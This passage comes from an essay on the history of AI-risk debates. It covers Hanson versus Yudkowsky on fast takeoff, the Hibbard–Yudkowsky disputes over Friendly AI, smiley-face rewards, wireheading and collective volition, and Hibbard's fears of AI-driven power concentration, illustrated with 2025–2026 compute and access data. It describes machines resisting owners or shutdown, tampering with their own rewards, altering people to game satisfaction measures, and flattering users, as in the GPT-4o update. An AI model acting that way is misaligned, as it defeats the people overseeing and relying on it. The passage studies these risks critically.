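Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to build tools that improve its other tools, keep the best ones secret, and emerge when it can undercut most industries in the world. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If a head start in self-improving tools could ever let a small group get far ahead of everyone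 else, Hanson thought, it should have done so then. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

He also argued that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but that farming and industry spread with much less inequality between the first adopters and the rest. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily than it used to. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers make it harder for one competitor to dominate, and he expected them to affect AI too.

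Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had improved people's tools but could not change their brains. Evolution had a similar limit, since it produced better animals without becoming much better at evolving. An AI that understood its own design could improve its ability to make improvements, he argued, so the history of ordinary tools was a poor guide. He thought a small group of programmers, and later a large supply of electronic data, would be enough to teach it.

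Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to their central disagreement on 10 December, when Hanson tried to restate Yudkowsky's claim. As he understood it, an AI would go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week. He put the growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings". (Twenty orders of magnitude is nearer 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.) Yudkowsky said this was not quite his view. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the machine had nanotechnology, and further growth after that. The next day he added that a jump taking two years would be fast enough for his argument.

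Hanson wanted to know why the returns would not shrink first. Yudkowsky pointed to the visible flaws in human thinking. Scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas, he said, that correcting this alone would speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold. Hanson was unimpressed:

> Just because I can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean

he can build a car, he went on. Someone can spot a flaw in a mind without knowing how to make a better mind. He also thought that much of a mind's ability might come from the knowledge it had accumulated, which a clever new design would not supply.

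On the evidence of 2008, Hanson had the better case. He could point to real inventions that behaved as he said, while Yudkowsky relied mainly on comparisons with the origin of life and of human intelligence. But people did the inventing in all of Hanson's recent precedents, so these are weak evidence about a machine that can invent things itself, which was the only case Yudkowsky cared about. Yudkowsky later wrote a long technical report on the returns to self-improvement and titled its final section "An Open Problem".

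How useful the off switch is also depends on which of them was right. If Hanson was right, a machine that resists its owner will face other machines of similar ability, along with the police, the courts and everyone who would lose if it succeeded, but if Yudkowsky was right, there may be nobody left who could stop it.

### Life under the machines

Hanson's future is gentler than Yudkowsky's, but people do not rule it. He expected computer copies of human brains, which he called "ems", to come first and more artificial minds later, with values drifting over time. Some of us might survive at the margins as "ancients". The inhabitants of this world would probably enforce limited property rights, such as in land, to keep the peace among themselves. That would leave even unproductive ancients a tiny share of an enormous income, enough to live on. Yudkowsky asked what would be good about a future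 in which almost nobody valued what people value now. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, and that some changes in values did not seem terrible to him. For example, copied minds might be only mildly upset by death if other recent copies were still alive.

Vinge imagined that superior machines might use us as we used oxen and donkeys, or protect us as environmentalists protect weaker species.

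A superintelligence might use people as a farmer uses oxen, which would be bad for them even while it needed their labour. It might need that labour only briefly, if at all, just as farmers had much less reason to keep oxen once tractors did the work better. A superintelligence that treated people as environmentalists treat a protected species would be a much kinder master. But it would still decide where people lived and how many there should be, without giving them a say, so they could be safe and comfortable and still have lost control completely.

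Yudkowsky thought a machine with the wrong goals might kill people rather than rule them. It would neither hate nor love them, but it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. Vinge also took extinction seriously. In 1993 he mentioned Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

But Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. A world of superior minds would still have jobs for minds of about human ability, built into devices or into the lower functions of larger intelligences. Some might only process signals. Others might be quite like people, but so devoted to one task that we would now consider them insane. Perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, but they might be the nearest thing left to human beings.

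Even in his most hopeful picture, the machines stayed in charge. He hoped they would be kind to people who chose to stay as they were, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

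## Giving machines motives that favour people

Omohundro's chess robot would have much less reason to resist its owner, however capable it became, if its goal were to make people's lives go well instead of to win at chess. Yudkowsky and Hibbard both thought the outcome depended on the motives machines were given, but they disagreed for years about how to choose them.

Markoff reported in 2009 that Yudkowsky's aim was Friendly AI, which means designing a machine's goals so that it stays beneficial to people as it grows more capable. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to describe the features such a machine would need. Hibbard published his first article on the subject the same year.

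### Why neither of them wanted rules

The best-known scheme for safe machines was the three laws for robots that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless obeying would cause such harm, and it must protect itself unless that would mean harming or disobeying someone.

Suppose a smoker asks for cigarettes from a robot whose laws forbid it to harm people or to stand by while they come to harm. The robot has to refuse, because fetching them would contribute to harm, and perhaps it should also take away the packet he already has, depending on what "harm" means. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement, which is why people have judges. He was uneasy about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking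 for loopholes" in the laws that governed it. He later accepted Kurzweil's premise that a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's safeguards, but he thought designers could build a machine that would not want to.

Yudkowsky also thought it was a mistake to start from a machine with hostile desires and then restrain it. *What is Friendly AI?*, an introduction to the theory, argues that a mind can have purposes of its own, unlike a tool, which serves any purpose its user likes. Yudkowsky thought the hard part was communicating to the machine what people mean by a word like "good", and that no list of definitions could do it.

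But replacing laws with motives does not remove the ambiguity in "harm". Someone still has to say what the machine should increase, and the two men quarrelled mostly about that.

### Hibbard's learner

Hibbard started from reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries out behaviour and keeps whatever raises some quantity. He thought that brains work this way. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, divided such a learner into four parts:

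- *Reinforcement values* are the quantities that the learner is built to increase or decrease. They act as its motives, as food and pain do for an animal.
- *Learning algorithms* find behaviour that moves those quantities in the right direction.
- A *world model* is a simulation, learned from experience, that the learner uses to trace causes and predict results.
- A *discount rate* fixes how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

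In 2008, nobody knew how to build learning algorithms or a world model good enough for real intelligence. Hibbard argued that people could still discuss a machine's values and discount rate, and that safety depended on these.

The discount rate can change which option a machine chooses, as an example with invented numbers shows. A drug would give someone a happiness score of 10 this year and 2 in each of the next nine years, while a good job would give them 6 in all ten. If the machine weights each year at 0.3 times the year before, the drug totals 10.9 and the job 8.6, so the machine supplies the drug. If it weights each year at 0.9 times the year before, the drug totals 21.0 and the job 39.1, so it helps the person get the job. Hibbard wanted the long term to count heavily, so that machines would not pander to people.

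He chose everyone's long-term life satisfaction as the main value. He considered a complex formula for human well-being, but thought that letting people say how their own lives were going respected their freedom more. Any mind far more intelligent than a natural human's, including that of a person who had enhanced their own brain, would have to hold this value.

Hibbard's machine would have no values that served its own interests. He thought even a wish for human company was risky, because some people want to be left alone, so he suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted to be with *it*. He also saw that a learner rewarded for accurate predictions might take resources from people to predict better. His machine would therefore add computing power only when its model predicted a net gain in people's happiness. This rule directly answers Omohundro's worry about machines that gather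 resources, although it relies on the machine's own forecast of the gain.

### Adding up happiness

A machine that values everyone's satisfaction has to combine many people's scores into one number. Hibbard warned in 2001 that a simple average might reward it for the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted unhappiness to weigh more than happiness, as it does for a mother who gives the most attention to the child who needs it most.

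He gave no formula, so this toy example uses square roots, one simple way to do it. Three people rate their lives from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Scores | Sum | Sum of square roots | Average of the living |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9, 9, 1 | 19 | 7.00 | 6.33 |
| B | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | 7.14 | 5.67 |
| A, after the third person dies | 9, 9 | 18 | 6.00 | 9.00 |

A has the higher plain sum, but B has the higher sum of square roots, because raising a value from 1 to 5 increases its square root more than raising one from 6 to 9 does.

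The last row shows the problem with averaging only the living. When the unhappy person in A dies, the average rises from 6.33 to 9, so a machine that maximises it has a reason to let them die or to kill them. Hibbard's remedy was to keep counting the dead at the lowest value, so that the death lowers the average to 6.00.

A sum would have reflected that loss anyway, but it has another fault. Ten people who each score 2 have a sum of 20, which is higher than A's, so the machine could do well by creating many miserable people. Hibbard therefore wanted something like an average, which doesn't rise just because there are more people.

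These rules can also interfere with one another. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) borrowed a principle from the philosopher John Rawls and proposed that machines maximise the happiness of the least happy. If the dead also count at 0, then after one death the machine can never raise the lowest score above 0. Hibbard noticed a similar difficulty with living people whom nothing can console, but said only that designers should avoid it. His 2008 version, which gives extra weight to unhappiness, does not have this flaw.

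### Smiles and happiness

All of this assumes the machine can tell when someone is happy. In 2001 Hibbard proposed having simple machines learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then permanently fixing the result as the motive of more capable machines.

Yudkowsky thought this would be fatal. He objected in a May 2003 message, quoted in a mailing-list reply by Hibbard (2003), that a machine could satisfy this motive with a euphoria drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work until it had the power to do either. In the draft of his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy, and named Hibbard's article as an example of technical failure.

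In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He called the assumptions of Yudkowsky's story contradictory because they require a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

They argued about it in June 2006, in long emails that they copied to several mailing lists. Yudkowsky (2006) granted that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, but replied that this is trivial, since a computer only has to check whether two pictures are identical. Sorting pictures into "smile" and "not a smile" the way people want is much harder, he argued, because nothing in a picture shows which group it belongs in.

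A three-by-three grid of black or white squares can form 512 pictures. If people label 500 of them with one of two categories, 12 remain, and there are 2^12 = 4,096 ways to classify the whole set that agree with every label. The learner's built-in biases determine which one it adopts. For real photographs, the number of possible classifications is vastly larger, and a machine trained before anybody could make molecular smiley faces has never seen one labelled.

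In *Magical Categories*, a blog post of August 2008, Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army. He had been unable to trace its source and did not vouch for it. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed their tests perfectly but did no better than chance at the Pentagon. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

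Hibbard (2006) answered that people face the same enormous choice and still agree about what counts as a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine, if rewarded for agreeing with people, will learn to classify things as they do. By then he had also given up the idea of fixing the recogniser permanently. Hibbard (2006) pointed Yudkowsky to a 2004 design with two learning processes. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded according to the happiness that the recogniser detects.

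Yudkowsky argued that a machine rewarded for agreement could manufacture things that count as agreement, just as one rewarded for smiles could manufacture smiles. Yudkowsky (2006) also argued that correction would come too late, because by the time people saw the smiley faces, the faces would far outnumber their "frantic frowns". He added that the "AI *is* the code", so designers are wrong to imagine it looking over the code and handing it back if the code does the wrong thing.

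Yudkowsky was right about the supposed contradiction. Hibbard's own design separates the machine's world model from its reinforcement values, so the model can accurately represent what people meant by "happiness" while the values reward something else. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. There is nothing incoherent about knowing what somebody wanted and having a different goal. Loosemore overlooked this when he later defended something close to Hibbard's reply in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, arguing that such a machine would be so incoherent that it would probably notice and repair itself.

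The two-process design is a better answer than Yudkowsky acknowledged, though, because it lets people keep correcting the machine as new cases arise. It works if the machine grows slowly enough for people to object before it can fake their agreement. When the two sides argued about Friendly AI in 2003, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a key difference between them was how quickly they expected the singularity to develop. That seems right, and it makes their dispute partly the same as the one Yudkowsky later had with Hanson.

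### Collective volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the account of what a friendly machine should aim for in Yudkowsky's 2001 work. By 2006 he could not think offhand of a positive proposal in the 2001 work that he would still call correct.

Yudkowsky proposed a machine that would act on the *volition* of humankind. He explained the term with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts. For humankind, the machine would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and if people were more like those they would wish to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where these wishes agreed.

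Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them, so a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, a young machine would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

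Hibbard had criticised the earlier theory for using words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, which would let the rich organisations most likely to build AI define them to suit themselves. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) pointed out that the machine could apply the theory's definition of friendliness only once it understood most people's minds in detail, so it would have to become superintelligent first. Hibbard also wanted to know what it would value until then.

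Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the new version was an improvement but raised several objections:

- People's wishes may never converge, since there are many possible futures and people might want different things in each. The machine would then decline to act, and somebody else would build a superintelligence without such scruples.
- The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, was unlikely to get there before Google, IBM or the Pentagon. If it did, the government would take over the project. Hibbard recalled George Davida, a computer science professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and found the government suppressing his work.
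- Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that the machine's goal would never change. Hibbard replied that Gödel's theorem leaves some truths unprovable in any consistent system of the kind such a proof would need.

The objection from Gödel is weak, because the existence of some unprovable truths does not show that this one is unprovable. The objection about convergence is much stronger. Shutting down safely is a sensible precaution for one project, but it does nothing about the next project.

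Hibbard also claimed that collective volition was quite close to his own design. He argued that any intelligent machine predicts the future, and that without the predictions, collective volition is a formula for combining what people want. The main difference he saw was that his machine would keep interacting with people, while Yudkowsky's would work out the answer in advance. Another difference is that Hibbard's machine goes by the satisfaction people express, and Yudkowsky's by what they would wish for if they understood the choice. If a machine can change the people themselves, the two can differ completely.

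### The error Hibbard admitted

Suppose the machine in the toy example finds a third option, C, in which it alters three people's brains so that they rate any life as a 10. Their ratings add up to 30, the square roots of the ratings add up to 9.49, and the average rating is 10. Nobody dies, and nobody is unhappy. C beats A and B on every rule Hibbard proposed, and the people in it are real, so recognising humans correctly does not rule out C.

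Hibbard conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012) that his machine would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that it could satisfy them more easily, and that the 2004 and 2008 versions had the same fault. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and declared the argument about smiley faces moot.

The retraction was honest, but it gave Yudkowsky too little credit. The euphoria drug in his 2003 message was already an example of changing people instead of improving their lives. Judging a change by the wishes people had before it would rule out C. That standard is closer to the example of Fred and his diamond than to Hibbard's original value.

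Hibbard was meanwhile working on a related problem called *wireheading*, in which a machine interferes with its own measurements instead of with people. Omohundro's robot that raises its win counter without playing is an example. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposed that the machine score the state of the world, as represented in its learned model, instead of the signals reaching its sensors. A machine that covered its cameras with pictures of happy people would then gain nothing, because its model would show that the people were no better off.

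Hibbard believed that this solved the problem. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, surveyed the literature and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, still thought ordinary reinforcement learning would lead to wireheading. They proposed a machine that treats rewards as evidence about what it should value, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper with those rewards.

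The quarrel ended more amicably than it began. The Singularity Institute gave Hibbard a prize for the best safety paper at a conference in 2012, and he became a research associate there that December, according to Hibbard's list of his writings. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) still held that no set of rules could describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically.

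### How developers set values in 2025 and 2026

The companies that build chatbots use a method that resembles Hibbard's two processes of 2004. They first train a neural network on an enormous amount of text. People then compare pairs of its answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second network scores highly. The reward in this method is approval of an answer, which is very different from everyone's long-term life satisfaction.

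Developers have also returned to written principles, mostly as training material. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on explained values and judgement, but it keeps a short list of things the models must never do. No company has built anything like collective volition.

Hibbard was right that machines could learn the human consensus. A current chatbot can explain why a galaxy full of smiley faces would not be happy, and it learned this from human writing, without anyone defining happiness for it. Yudkowsky expected teaching machines such ideas to be far harder, but his main concern was what a machine would pursue, and one that can explain happiness may still pursue something else.

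A small case from 2025 supports Yudkowsky's prediction of what would go wrong if machines were rewarded for producing signs of satisfaction. In April, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it began withdrawing the update within days. The company explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. But people noticed the fault and corrected it in time, as Hibbard's 2004 design had assumed they would.

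## Machines that serve their owners

If designers learned to give a machine exactly the goals they wanted, that would settle the quarrel over smiley faces, but everyone else would still have to ask whose goals the machine had been given. Hibbard made this point in 2010 when he warned that the machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans".

Hibbard came to see this as the greatest threat from AI, and expected politics to make it worse. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, an August 2011 conference talk, he predicted political support for designs that stop AI from taking control of everyone. But he thought politics would probably also favour "teaming AI with wealthy and powerful humans". A machine that seizes power threatens billionaires and presidents too, so they have good reason to fund protection against it, but much less reason to protect other people from their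 own obedient machines.

### What equality depends on

Hibbard's 2008 paper starts from the social contract, by which he meant the laws, morals and conventions that let people live together. In the version of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, rulers and subjects had different rights. In modern societies everyone has the same rights, and any special powers belong to offices that people hold for a time. Hibbard thought this arrangement relied on three assumptions:

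- *Humans all have roughly the same intelligence.* People assume this when they say that a competitive economy gives everyone an equal opportunity.
- *Humans have much the same motives.* Tax codes and many other laws depend on predictions of what people will want.
- *Humans have limited life spans of roughly equal length.* Governments assume this when they promise pensions for life and expect inheritance taxes to stop family fortunes from growing for ever.

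The new technology would let engineers build minds of any size, with any motives, that ran indefinitely, and people might change their own brains in the same ways.

To show how alike people are, Hibbard pointed out that computers had already matched Kasparov at chess, which set him apart from other people, but were nowhere near the skills of language and movement that he shared with everyone. Machines have since learned to use language, so the example is dated. It was also not very good evidence about people, because a skill can be hard to program and still vary a lot from person to person. But Hibbard only needed to show that people differ much less than machines could, and the difference between any two adults is small if one machine can be a million times the size of another.

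Hibbard expected the most intelligent minds to discuss society in terms that ordinary people could not understand. He thought that if their values resembled those of people today, they would exclude the less intelligent from important decisions, "just as adults exclude children now". He feared ordinary human selfishness combined with much greater intelligence, and did not think that intelligence alone makes a mind domineering. He therefore wanted to regulate the motives of enhanced people as well as those of machines.

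In 2005, Hibbard described a long trend towards equality, which included the end of slavery in most places and the replacement of monarchies by democracies. He attributed it partly to people's social instincts and partly to their roughly equal intelligence. He was explaining why equal rights had spread, not what justifies them, so his account doesn't imply that a slow learner has a weaker claim than a genius not to be robbed.

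He offered little evidence for this. Slavery lasted for thousands of years even though slaves were as intelligent as their owners, so equal intelligence is clearly not enough to secure equal rights. It may still be necessary. Excluded people have been able to learn the language of the law, organise and win arguments, but people who could not follow the arguments would have to rely on the goodwill of those who could.

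### Children, animals and the courts

Hibbard thought different levels of intelligence would "certainly" lead to different legal rights, because in some cases they already do. Children have a separate legal system, and animals have a very different status from people. In many jurisdictions, someone whose mental defect prevents them from understanding that an act is wrong is not legally responsible for it. The US Supreme Court held in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) that executing people with intellectual disabilities is cruel and unusual punishment. In the first half of the twentieth century, the United States and other countries sterilised such people by force.

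Among these precedents, the insanity defence and the Atkins ruling protect people by holding them less responsible, while sterilisation took away a basic right. Children are both protected and restricted, since adults make decisions for them but are supposed to act in their interest. Children also grow up, and everyone who makes rules for them was once a child. Ordinary people among superintelligent minds might be closer to animals, which never gain the right to vote.

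A more serious problem for Hibbard is that the law does not generally rank adults by intelligence. It sets a minimum, and above that a physicist and a farm labourer have one vote each. If the minimum stays the same, ordinary people will still meet it however intelligent machines become.

His argument therefore works only if the minimum rises. This could happen if, for example, contracts became so complex that only machines could follow them. A court might then reasonably appoint a guardian for an ordinary adult, as courts now do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. The precedents suggest how inequality could enter the law without anyone repealing a right, but they do not justify the word "certainly".

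### Wealth that buys intelligence

Hibbard wrote in 2008 that some people in democratic societies already had nearly a million times the wealth of an average person. He thought that if they could buy correspondingly more intelligent brains, use them in their own interest and live indefinitely, they would eventually "own and rule the world". In 2010 he added that class mobility would become impossible, because the rich would use their wealth to buy intelligence and then use that intelligence to gain more wealth.

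In a hypothetical example, two families start with equal fortunes, but one has a better machine managing its money and earns 6 per cent a year while the other earns 3 per cent. After a century, the first family's fortune has grown about 339-fold and the second's about 19-fold, so the first family has roughly 18 times as much.

That calculation includes only compound interest, but in Hibbard's loop the richer family also spends part of its lead on better machines, which raise its rate of return. The last column of the table shows the result if its rate rises by one percentage point every 25 years, from 6 to 7, 8 and then 9 per cent.

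| Years | Relative wealth at a steady 6 per cent against 3 | Relative wealth if the 6 per cent keeps rising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 75 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 100 | 18 | 72 |

Death interrupts this process. If only the richer family paid a 40 per cent inheritance tax three times in the century, its 18-fold lead would fall to about 4-fold. An owner who never died would not pay the tax, so Hibbard's third assumption matters as much here as his first.

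A larger machine brain may not earn its owner a higher return. If a machine that costs ten times as much finds only slightly better investments, the extra income may not cover its price, and the owner could not keep using the returns to buy larger machines. Rich families with equally good machines would also bid against each other for the same investments and push the returns down. But this would mostly reduce the differences among the rich. It would not help a family that lives by its labour, and Hibbard expected machines to outcompete people for every job.

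### Orders that nobody refuses

Hibbard worried about organisations as well as rich individuals. A person's motives combine self-interest with some compassion, but a company could build a mind whose only value was profit, and a government could build one whose only value was political or military power. He saw a hint of this in existing companies. Some multinational mining companies had poisoned indigenous people living near their mines, and the companies' stockholders would have been horrified to see such behaviour in their own lives. He expected owners to be just as detached from what their intelligent machines did.

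Hibbard admitted that people often show little compassion, and that the social contract has sanctions for this. But a company still needs employees to carry out its plans, and some employees will object, leak documents or resign. A machine that values only profit would do none of these things.

This example is hard to reconcile with the idea of an obedient machine, though. By Omohundro's reasoning, a machine built only to increase profits would have reason to resist an owner who wanted to change its goal for moral reasons, so it might keep pursuing profit against its owners' wishes.

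Hibbard also proposed measuring a mind's power by how many people it can know well, a number he put at about 200 for a human. In 2008 Google's servers already held the search histories of hundreds of millions of users, and he expected these records to develop into detailed models of people's minds once the servers could converse. Eventually a server would know billions of people, ten million times as many as a human can. Its owner could then predict how individual voters and buyers would behave, while pollsters have only statistics about groups.

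Part of this has happened. OpenAI's products have around one billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Many of those users tell a chatbot far more than they would type into a search box, but a company that has these conversations is still far from knowing its users well enough to steer an election.

Hibbard's most alarming case is the army. When he wrote, the US military was planning to automate and network the battlefield through Future Combat Systems, a project estimated to cost $127 billion. He worried that wars without casualties would be politically easy to start. He thought intelligent weapons would eventually let a small group rule "without the need for the cooperation of citizen soldiers".

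A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on thousands of people, some of whom may have relatives in the crowd. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. Perfectly obedient weapons would remove this check, so progress on the problem of control would also weaken it. A robot army would still need people to build, fuel and repair it, so the ruler would depend on them until machines did that work too.

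Hibbard thought superintelligent machines could produce enough to make everyone wealthy, and their owners might share the goods at almost no cost to themselves. But if the owners changed their minds, other people would have little to bargain with, because the owners would no longer need them as workers or soldiers.

### Rival owners and falling prices

One reply to Hibbard is that many owners will compete, so no single owner can rule. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used by five leading developers in December 2025 support this. The estimates are given in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and cover research, training and running the finished models.

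| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

None of them dominates, and the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI also thinks the leading labs probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow much larger within a few years.

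Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, mostly from a few large cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. These estimates rely on company disclosures and outside analysts, and exclude chips smuggled into China.

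Competing with these companies would be very expensive for a newcomer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest of them would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026. Competition among a handful of such owners should keep prices down and make rule by one of them less likely. But Hibbard feared rule by an elite, which can have several members, so competition among them only partly addresses his concern.

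Kurzweil's answer about falling prices is more convincing about living standards than about the balance of power between rich and poor. Suppose the price of computing halves every year, and a rich buyer always spends a thousand times as much as a poor one. After ten years both get about a thousand times as much computing for their money, but the rich buyer still has a thousand times more than the poor one. That ratio will matter less if extra computing power eventually stops making a mind much more capable. The developers do not seem to expect that point to come soon, since OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025.

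### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are a better reply. Their developers publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without the developers' permission. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a general index of capability, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some tasks, including six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

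Even seven months is much shorter than the delay of years Kurzweil expected. This is the strongest evidence against Hibbard's picture of intelligence that only the rich can buy. It also weakens his claim that class mobility will be impossible, because a small company can now start with a model that was close to the best half a year ago.

Running an open model still takes chips, however. Someone who downloads it on to one machine has the same program as a company with a million chips. In Hibbard's terms, though, the company has a larger brain, because it can run far more copies or let each copy work on a problem for much longer.

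How much four months matters also depends on how fast machines improve. In 2005 Hibbard worried that if an intelligence explosion came soon after intelligent machines began to affect the public, the people who controlled the machines might control the world before voters could respond. A four-month lead is a commercial advantage on Hanson's view of progress but could be decisive on Yudkowsky's.

### Who decides on access

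Hibbard put his hopes in democratic control. He expected the most technically advanced countries to build these machines first, and noted that those countries were democracies. But he thought that democracy worked best on issues the public understood and cared about, and that lobbyists usually decided the rest.

In June 2026 the US government limited the freedom of two companies to sell their own AI models. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6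 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called this a temporary step and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

Officials worried about hackers, and there was a real case for caution with models good at finding software flaws. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

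This counts against the idea that the companies which own the machines will simply rule, but it is less clearly an example of democratic control. An elected government made the decisions, but voters can judge them only if they know how officials choose who gets access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described companies eager to join a "trusted partner" programme that gave members early access to the most advanced models, and reported confusion about how it worked. For excluded companies and foreign users, the result was much as Hibbard had feared, since the strongest systems served people somebody else had picked.

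Outside scrutiny of the companies has also grown, mostly because AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the company has agreed to give four independent evaluators deep access to its models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions".

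That check is sensible, but it covers only machines that disobey. A model that faithfully helped its developer against everyone else would pass. Public pressure has produced checks on whether the machines obey the company, but not on what the company tells them to do, so Hibbard's 2011 prediction looks correct so far, at least in this case.

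## Control lost through dependence on machines

A company or government can lose control of even perfectly obedient machines if it can no longer manage without them. This could happen without a superintelligence or a revolt. Richard Dooling suggested in October 2008 that Wall Street might already be in this position.

Dooling's op-ed, which Edge reprinted, was about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a bundle of mortgages gets repaid. He wrote that bankers had fed $1 trillion of risky mortgage debt into their computers and created $62 trillion of "imaginary wealth". He argued that because only computers could follow these contracts and governments had left them unregulated, there was "nobody but the machines in charge". He ended with Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, asking Congress for emergency money. Senator Jon Tester, a farmer from Montana,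 asked why Congress had only a week to decide on $700 billion, and Dooling suggested that Paulson could have answered that "the computers have demanded it".

### Where the passage came from

Dooling called his long quotation about drifting into dependence a "party trick" that he had learned from Kurzweil. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had quoted the same passage and withheld the name of its author, Theodore Kaczynski, until the next page. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, found it there and reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in Wired magazine. Joy had no sympathy for Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning" and went on to argue for relinquishment, which means giving up technologies that are too dangerous.

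Joy showed the passage to his friends. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes in Kurzweil's scenario, in which people merge with robots, would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this. In Kaczynski's account, however, people lose control by getting used to each change.

The passage is paragraph 173 of the manifesto that The Washington Post (1995) printed. Dooling cut the sentence explaining why people would drift into dependence: they will hand over more decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones". He also left out the assumption in the preceding paragraph that computer scientists have built machines able to do everything better than people. If people kept control of such machines, Kaczynski expected a "tiny elite" to hold it, and Hibbard later expected much the same. The computers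 of 2008 were far less capable, so Dooling was applying the argument to much weaker machines than Kaczynski had in mind.

### From delegation to dependence

The argument can survive that change, because each of its steps requires only that machines be better at some particular job:

1. *Delegation.* A machine makes certain decisions better or more cheaply than people do, so people let it make them.
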